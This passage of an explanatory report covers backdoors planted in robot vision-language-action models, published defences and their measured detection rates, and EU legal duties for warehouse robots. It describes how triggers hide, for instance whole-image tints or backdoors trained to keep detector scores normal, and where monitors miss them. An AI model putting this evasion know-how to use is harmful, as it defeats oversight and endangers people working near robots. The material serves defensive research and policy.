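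The search is much shorter if the trigger works wherever it appears in the image. BadVLA's trigger worked almost equally well in any position, so one run per object, or about 17 hours in total, would probably find it. But DropVLA's red circle almost never worked in the centre of the image, so a tester who tried only that position would miss it. A simulator can run many trials at once, so 108,000 runs are practical for a maker with a good virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings.

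More computing power doesn't help if the tester's list of candidate triggers omits the real one. The patch that Huang and colleagues used against the TurtleBot3 measures 16 by 16 pixels in the robot's image. Even in black and white, a patch of that size has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, or roughly 10⁷⁷. Their backdoor responds to a family of patches, so the tester wouldn't need an exact match, but the tester doesn't know the family. The list would also have to cover words, starting poses and, for a walking robot, the ground under its feet.

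### Changing the image or inspecting the weights

A defender who can't see inside the model can still try to disrupt the trigger by altering the camera images before the model receives them. Strong JPEG compression barely lowered BadVLA's average attack success rate (ASR), and random noise lowered it only to 94.1%. Every run with the trigger still failed. ASR fell only because the robot did worse without the trigger, which BadVLA's formula counts against the attack. Noise lowered the success rate without the trigger from 95.8% to 91.3%. Fu and colleagues repeated both tests on BadVLA and INFUSE, and again the robot completed no task with the trigger in view.

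A buyer who has the model's weights can look for signs of a backdoor before the robot moves. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AttenTD, which examines a language model's attention, or how strongly the network draws on each part of its input when it processes the other parts. In backdoored models, some of the units that compute attention concentrate it on the trigger word regardless of context. The same work describes TABDet, which examines the model's final outputs instead and applies to several kinds of language task. The backdoored models released with AttenTD only classify the sentiment of a text, a very different task from steering a robot.

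Resetting suspicious modules weakened INFUSE in Fu and colleagues' tests but barely affected BadVLA, whose average attack success rate was still 99.9%. A valid signature on the model doesn't rule out a backdoor, since it proves only who released the weights.

### Repainting the suspicious part of the image

Other defences leave the weights unchanged and monitor the model's internal activations while it runs. To use them, the operator must be able to read those activations and have a set of runs known to be free of the trigger.

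Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, found that the early layers of a backdoored model treat a triggered image much like a normal one, while the later layers shift their attention to the trigger. Their defence, Bera, uses this in three steps:

- It compares each image token, the list of numbers b that represents one patch of the picture, with tokens from clean runs. The distance is (b − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ), where μ is the average clean token and Σ describes how clean tokens vary. A token beyond a set distance is suspicious.
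- It keeps only those suspicious tokens that also belong to the group with the most attention in the later layers.
- It masks the matching patches, fills them in with a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and passes the repaired image to the robot's model.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots running OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, with 30 trials of each of four tasks, including picking up a can and shaking hands. The trigger, a checkerboard that filled 10% of the view, made the robots carry out the attacker's unsafe action in 90% to 97% of trials without Bera and in 3% to 13% with it. Bera lowered normal task success by at most one trial in 30. The robots sometimes failed their proper task even when Bera prevented the attack. With DexGraspVLA, they completed it in 74% of triggered trials.

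The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate or a delay, so it's unclear how often Bera would repaint a harmless object or whether it runs fast enough for a moving robot. Bera also did worse against a red bottle cap, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cap fitting naturally into the scene.

Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA first decides whether something is wrong and only then looks for the cause. For each image patch and each layer of the model, it calculates an uncertainty

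U = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the model's vocabulary and E is the total evidence the model has gathered for all the entries in it. In a normal scene, U varies from patch to patch. In the backdoored models, the trigger makes U almost uniform across the image in the later layers and unusually uneven in the first one. TrustVLA combines several such signs into one score and compares it with a threshold set from clean runs.

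If the score is too high, TrustVLA covers small areas of the image, each no larger than 16 of the 256 patches, and recalculates the score. When covering an area brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA paints that area out. If no area does, the robot should stop.

In LIBERO, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of each. With the BadVLA trigger painted out, the robot completed 84.0% to 97.6% of its tasks across suites, and success without the trigger fell by at most 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a real arm, with a purple block as the trigger. When the block was present, TrustVLA raised success from 1 run in 30 to 15 on one task and 24 on another. When the block was absent, the arm succeeded in 17 and 28 runs, respectively.

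The monitoring adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to each request for new actions, which otherwise takes a little over 100 milliseconds. A request that includes a search for the trigger takes much longer, about 0.4 seconds based on the published averages, if the search accounts for all the extra time. An AMR moving at 1.3 metres per second would travel about half a metre in that time, so it would have to slow down or stop while TrustVLA repaired the image.

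Fu and colleagues acknowledge that TrustVLA can repair an image only if the trigger is compact. It has no area it can safely paint out when the trigger is a tint over the whole image or part of an object the robot has to handle. They also make no claim about triggers outside the image, or about attackers who train the backdoor to keep the score normal, although TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs in two small tests of such training. In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy presented backdoors designed to evade detectors, though some checks of the robot's behaviour still flag them.

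### Does detection work on unfamiliar tasks?

TrustVLA's clean runs came from the same environment as its tests. *TMT*, a paper from October 2026, addresses the harder case of tasks that the trusted runs don't include. Its detector consists of two small networks trained on those runs. One learns what the tokens entering the model's main network normally look like, given the tokens from the previous request. The other predicts how the tokens change between two neighbouring layers. TMT raises an alarm if the first network's anomaly score or the second's prediction error exceeds its threshold. It doesn't alter the images or the actions, so it affects normal work only through false alarms.

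In the main test, the detectors were trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and evaluated on the other seven, with OpenVLA-OFT as the model. The test also included TrustVLA. The delay is the average number of requests to the model between the trigger's appearance and the alarm.

| Attack | Detected by TMT | TMT false alarms | TMT delay | Detected by TrustVLA | TrustVLA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
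| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 18.00% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.60% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.40% | 0.40% |

A rival team reported these results for TrustVLA. Unfamiliar tasks don't explain them, because even with trusted runs from every task, TrustVLA caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs and 10.0% of DropVLA runs. Fu and colleagues had derived their warning signs from BadVLA and INFUSE, and GoBA and DropVLA evidently don't produce those signs reliably. Under GoBA, the robot moves in an orderly way but toward the wrong goal. VicOne's robot, which drives smoothly past a floor marker, would resemble GoBA more than BadVLA, so TrustVLA's near-perfect scores are weak evidence that it would detect that attack.

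TMT's alarm for DropVLA also comes too late to stop the arm from dropping what it is holding. The gripper opens almost at once, while the alarm follows more than five requests later on average, and each request produces a series of movements.

TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on an earlier detection, because TMT chooses which pair of layers to monitor only after its first network has helped catch the backdoor on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, that first network alone caught 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. If a rare trigger first appears during an unfamiliar task, the operator won't yet have the detection required to choose the layers.

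On a real WidowX arm, TMT detected every GoBA run in two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. So did RND, a simpler method that looked only at the robot's state. RND had caught none of the GoBA runs in simulation with the same model, π0.5, so the physical test was probably easy.

An operator who has identified the trigger can try to remove the backdoor. The TMT paper's method for this needs images that contain the trigger. It uses two copies of the backdoored model and trains one to act with the trigger in view as the other acts without it. In LIBERO-10, this raised success with the trigger from below 1% to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while success without it fell by at most 2.2 points.

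### Checking the plan and limiting the action

If a language model writes the robot's plan, a second language model can check the plan before the robot moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) develops such a check. It could be used against the planner backdoor MuTRAP, since Al Nahian and colleagues had left defences against MuTRAP to future work.

PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the robot's surroundings. A trusted language model then judges the plan one step at a time and tracks how each step would change those surroundings. This is meant to catch harm spread over several innocent-looking steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee machine.

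Altaweel and colleagues tested six language models on household plans, some with harmful steps hidden in them. Showing the model the whole plan at once, the simpler method, often worked better than having it judge the plan step by step. With the whole plan, Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the malicious plans, and 92.9% of the plans it flagged were malicious. Phi-4 caught only 50.7%. Judging step by step helped weaker models such as Phi-4, but with Grok-3-mini it lowered the share of flagged plans that were malicious to 68.9%, because the model flagged harmless steps such as walking towards an object in another room.

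In a warehouse, where nearly all plans are harmless, a much smaller share of the alarms would be justified. PROTEA also can't check a VLA that outputs movements without a written plan. A dangerous plan for an AMR may also look ordinary, since an order to drive to aisle 7 does harm only if someone is working there.

A monitor that limits the robot's actions doesn't have to recognise the backdoor at all. One approach that Altaweel and colleagues mention uses "safe sets", meaning sets of states in which the robot can be kept out of danger. For an AMR, the rule might be that it must always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead, d. With reaction time t and deceleration a, the highest speed that allows this is

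v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

For a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.2 m/s², values that fit the MiR250, the speed limit is about 1.23 metres per second with one metre clear and 0.79 with half a metre. The monitor reduces any faster command, whether it comes from a backdoor, a misleading sign or an ordinary mistake. A safety-rated scanner enforces a similar rule in certified hardware, but stops the robot instead of slowing it.

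The rule is useless if the measurement of d comes from the corrupted model. A monitor also permits any harmful act that stays within its limits. The TurtleBot3's software capped its speed and turning rate regardless of the policy's output, and Huang and colleagues' attack still drove it into an obstacle. More specific rules could prevent more of these acts, but someone has to write them, and Altaweel and colleagues note that such rules usually don't carry over to new settings.

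### How many false alarms would a fleet see?

Suppose 50 AMRs each do 100 jobs a day and one job corresponds to one run in the TMT tests. The 5,000 jobs would produce about 29 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.57% and about 430 at 8.57%. If every alarm stops a robot and a worker needs three minutes to restart it, restarts would take nearly an hour and a half of work a day at the lower rate and more than 21 hours at the higher one.

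A real attack would be hard to find among so many alarms. If a backdoor activates in one job a day, the chance that a given alarm is genuine is roughly

D / (D + 4,999F)

where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. With TMT's figures for GoBA, this is 0.834 / (0.834 + 428), or about one alarm in 500. With its figures for BadVLA, it is about one in 30. Staff who have checked hundreds of false alarms may well stop looking closely.

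TrustVLA gave no false alarms in 2,000 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.15%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of giving none in 2,000 runs, and this fleet would get seven or eight false alarms a day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, and some papers leave this tradeoff out of their main score. *PolicyGuard* (2026), on detecting backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step with the backdoor active gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect. In the TMT comparison, an older detector, STRIP, had an AUROC of 0.94 for GoBA but caught only 4% of the triggered runs at its actual threshold.

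Operators could make false alarms less disruptive by slowing the robot to walking pace or below instead of stopping it. They could also record where the alarms occur. A trigger fixed to the floor would cause repeated alarms at one point on the map, although a harmless new sign might do the same.

### Has anyone tried this on a mobile robot?

Bera, TrustVLA and TMT were not tested on a robot driving through a building. Bera ran on two humanoids, but only for tasks they did with their hands. Altaweel and colleagues had an arm on a wheeled base carry out a malicious plan by throwing away a box containing medicine. This demonstrated the danger of such plans, but they reported no detection results from this test. Huang and colleagues did not test any detector on their TurtleBot3.

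Their floor patch covers about 3.6% of the robot's image, within TrustVLA's size limit. But TrustVLA and Bera both depend on a large model's tokens and attention, which the TurtleBot3's small policy network doesn't have. *PolicyGuard* is closer to this case because it deals with reinforcement learning. Its tests include TrojDRL, one of the older attacks that Huang and colleagues tried on the robot, but those tests use a small patch fixed in a corner of the image.

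Detectors may also give more false alarms on an AMR than on an arm at a table. TMT's false-alarm rate for GoBA was 0.6% on familiar tasks and 8.57% on unfamiliar ones, and an AMR meets new combinations of pallets, people and light all day. An operator could collect trusted runs on every route, but those runs must not contain the trigger. If the trigger is a yellow floor marker already used throughout the building, the detector will learn to treat it as normal.

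## What do law and safety standards require at each layer?

No detector can yet certify that a robot's model is clean, so a buyer also depends on what the law requires of the manufacturer. Three European Union laws matter for a warehouse AMR. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, and the AI Act covers AI systems that could harm people.

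Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act explicitly requires anyone to verify a model's weights, as VicOne states, but both have broader duties that cover weights in some cases. VicOne's text omits the Machinery Regulation, which may matter more for an AMR than either law.

### Which duties apply in December 2026?

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe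 incident.

This duty also covers robots that manufacturers sold before it began. It wouldn't have required reports on most of the robot flaws described above, because researchers found them and no attacker is known to have used them. The 24-hour limit may be hard to enforce. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability.

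The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The MiR250's design life is nearly five years at 16 hours a day on weekdays, so one sold in November 2027 could work until 2032 without having to meet those requirements. An update that replaced its navigation software with a VLA might count as a substantial modification, because a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements.

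Manufacturers still follow the 2006 Machinery Directive for machine safety. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, only the Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, with no transitional phase. A fleet of 50 AMRs bought today would therefore be subject to the reporting duty but not to the newer rules on secure design.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover model weights?

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a product to "protect the integrity of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data, personal or other", as well as commands, programs and configuration, against any change the user has not authorised. Stored model weights are data, so the Act covers them by implication. A manufacturer could comply by having the robot check the weights against a signed hash. The words "otherwise processed" plausibly extend the duty to weights in working memory,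 which FlipVLA alters.

The duty is much less useful against a backdoor planted during training. If a manufacturer unknowingly fine-tunes a poisoned base model and installs the result, nobody has made an unauthorised change to the robot. The Act also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but this doesn't cover a backdoor that is still hidden. The manufacturer must still meet general duties to provide security appropriate to the risks and to take due care with components from other firms. It is not yet settled how thoroughly these duties require it to investigate a downloaded checkpoint.

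Manufacturers must have a secure way to distribute updates. Unitree's unsigned firmware packages would be hard to defend under this rule. Manufacturers must also supply security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. This could let an operator fix a network flaw immediately while taking longer to test a new model.

The Act requires a software bill of materials that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so a minimal list could omit a package like LiteLLM if another tool had installed it. Manufacturers can choose whether to show the list to customers, but the authorities can ask for it.

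Most of the responsibility falls on the robot's manufacturer, which can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breaks the Act's main requirements. Someone who publishes a free software component for others to build into their products, and earns no money from it, generally isn't supplying it commercially under the Act. It is less clear how this exemption applies to a free checkpoint, because the Act defines open-source software by its source code and a file of weights has none. Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

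AMRs don't appear on the Act's lists of important and critical products, so their manufacturers can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

### When are the weights critical to safety?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to identify the "software and data" that are critical for meeting its safety requirements and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Because the rule includes data, it can cover a robot model's weights whether or not a court would call them software.

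Whether a model is critical depends on the robot's design. On a MiR250, the scanner and the safety PLC stop the robot, so the PLC's program and the protective-field settings are critical, while a model that only chooses the route probably isn't. If a robot relied on a VLA to detect people, the VLA's weights would clearly be critical. Speed zones are harder to classify. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and could increase the risk if it failed. If a manufacturer relies on slow zones at blind corners to prevent collisions, the software that applies them seems to meet this definition, and so would a learned model that controls the speed.

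The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep an independent scanner, because they then have fewer components to protect. It would also make it hard to justify a new machine with default passwords on its safety PLC, like those on older MiR robots.

The Regulation also requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software, whether legitimate or not. A log of interventions and of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These records could help investigators learn when someone replaced a model, if the manufacturer treats the model as part of the software.

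The most relevant provision for runtime attacks requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This could cover a laser aimed at a LiDAR or a printed sign meant to redirect the robot. Researchers have published demonstrations of both, so manufacturers will find it harder to call such attacks unforeseeable. The provision doesn't specify which attacks a robot must withstand or how to test it.

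Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A VLA learns during training, but its weights normally stay fixed once it is on the robot, so a manufacturer could argue that these rules don't apply.

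The two laws also differ for companies that build robots for their own use. The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products supplied on the market, so robots that Amazon builds for its own warehouses may fall outside it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer. If Amazon brings its successor to Proteus to Europe after 20 January 2027, as its plans suggest, the Regulation should apply to those robots.

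### What happened to the AI Act's rule on poisoning?

Of the three laws, only the AI Act mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention hashes or weights, but a base checkpoint is a pre-trained component, and a provider that never examined its checkpoint would struggle to show that it had taken such measures. VicOne's claim is therefore right about the article's wording but understates what providers must do.

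Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which exempts such systems from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of the affected AI.

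Legislators wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved rather than dropped. That fairly describes the plan, since the Commission must ensure a consistent level of protection, but EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The move itself adds no delay, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products to 2 August 2028.

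Even then, the poisoning rule may not cover every AMR. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Safety components include parts whose malfunction endangers people or property, which could describe a model that steers a 300-kilogram robot. But a manufacturer with an independent scanner would probably argue that its model doesn't endanger anyone.

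A patrol robot that identifies people from a distance could also come under the AI Act, because remote biometric identification is on a separate list of high-risk uses. The full rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. They would apply to the identification system, but not necessarily to the model that drives the robot.

### Which standards fill in the details?

These laws mostly state what a manufacturer must achieve, and technical standards describe how. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially referenced for a law, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. As of 27 July 2026, no harmonised standard was available for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

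Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points to EN 50742 and IEC 62443-4-2 for the regulation's rule on corruption. The testing and certification company Nemko describes EN 50742 as still under development. IEC 62443 is an existing series on the security of industrial control systems, and Part 4-2 covers their components. Its requirements include user authentication and software integrity checks, and they are stricter for components that should resist more capable attackers. Like signatures, these integrity checks don't reveal a backdoor planted in training.

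The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where a security breach could affect safety. The standard mainly covers robot arms, so it matters most for AMRs that carry one. ISO 3691-4 covers the driving base.

The Cyber Resilience Act lets buyers set stricter security requirements than the law does, so even before the standards arrive, a warehouse operator could ask for independently supplied hashes of the model weights, a full list of base models and datasets, and control over when updates are installed.

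### Does the American ban make robots more secure?

The United States has restricted robots based on where they are made. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, added foreign-made robots to its Covered List, which blocks new imports on security grounds (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*).

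*US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ban covers new foreign-made humanoid and quadruped robots. The FCC said it imposed the ban because the robots pose cybersecurity and other national security risks, and because production abroad leaves American supply chains open to disruption. China has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids.

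The AP reported that Beijing accused the United States of protectionism. Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li told Chan that the ban protects American developers from potential price competition but will not significantly slow China's development of humanoids.

It isn't clear whether the ban affects wheeled AMRs. Chan mentions only humanoids and quadrupeds, but *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) describes the category as "advanced robotic equipment", which could include wheeled robots.

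The security argument has some basis, given the repeated flaws in Unitree's robots and the company's slow response to some reports. But the ban applies to new versions, so it doesn't repair or remove the robots already in use. It also doesn't require any manufacturer to sign updates or check weights, so an American robot could still contain a poisoned checkpoint or a tampered package. Chan reports that the United States is also considering controls on Chinese open-source AI models. These would affect the training pipeline more directly, but they would also be based on a model's origin rather than on whether anyone had tested it.

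### Duties by layer

The table lists the main EU duties for a new warehouse AMR.

| Layer | Duty | Who bears it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | List software components, at least the top-level ones | Manufacturer selling the robot | 11 December 2027 |
| Training pipeline | Take measures against data and model poisoning, if the AI is high-risk | Manufacturer, under rules the Commission has yet to write | By 2 August 2028 |
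| System infrastructure | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturer selling the robot | Since 11 September 2026 |
| System infrastructure | Protect safety-critical software and data, and record changes | Manufacturer, including one building for its own use | 20 January 2027 |
| System infrastructure | Protect stored data and programs, and distribute updates securely | Manufacturer selling the robot | 11 December 2027 |
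| Runtime perception | Make control systems withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | Manufacturer, including one building for its own use | 20 January 2027 |
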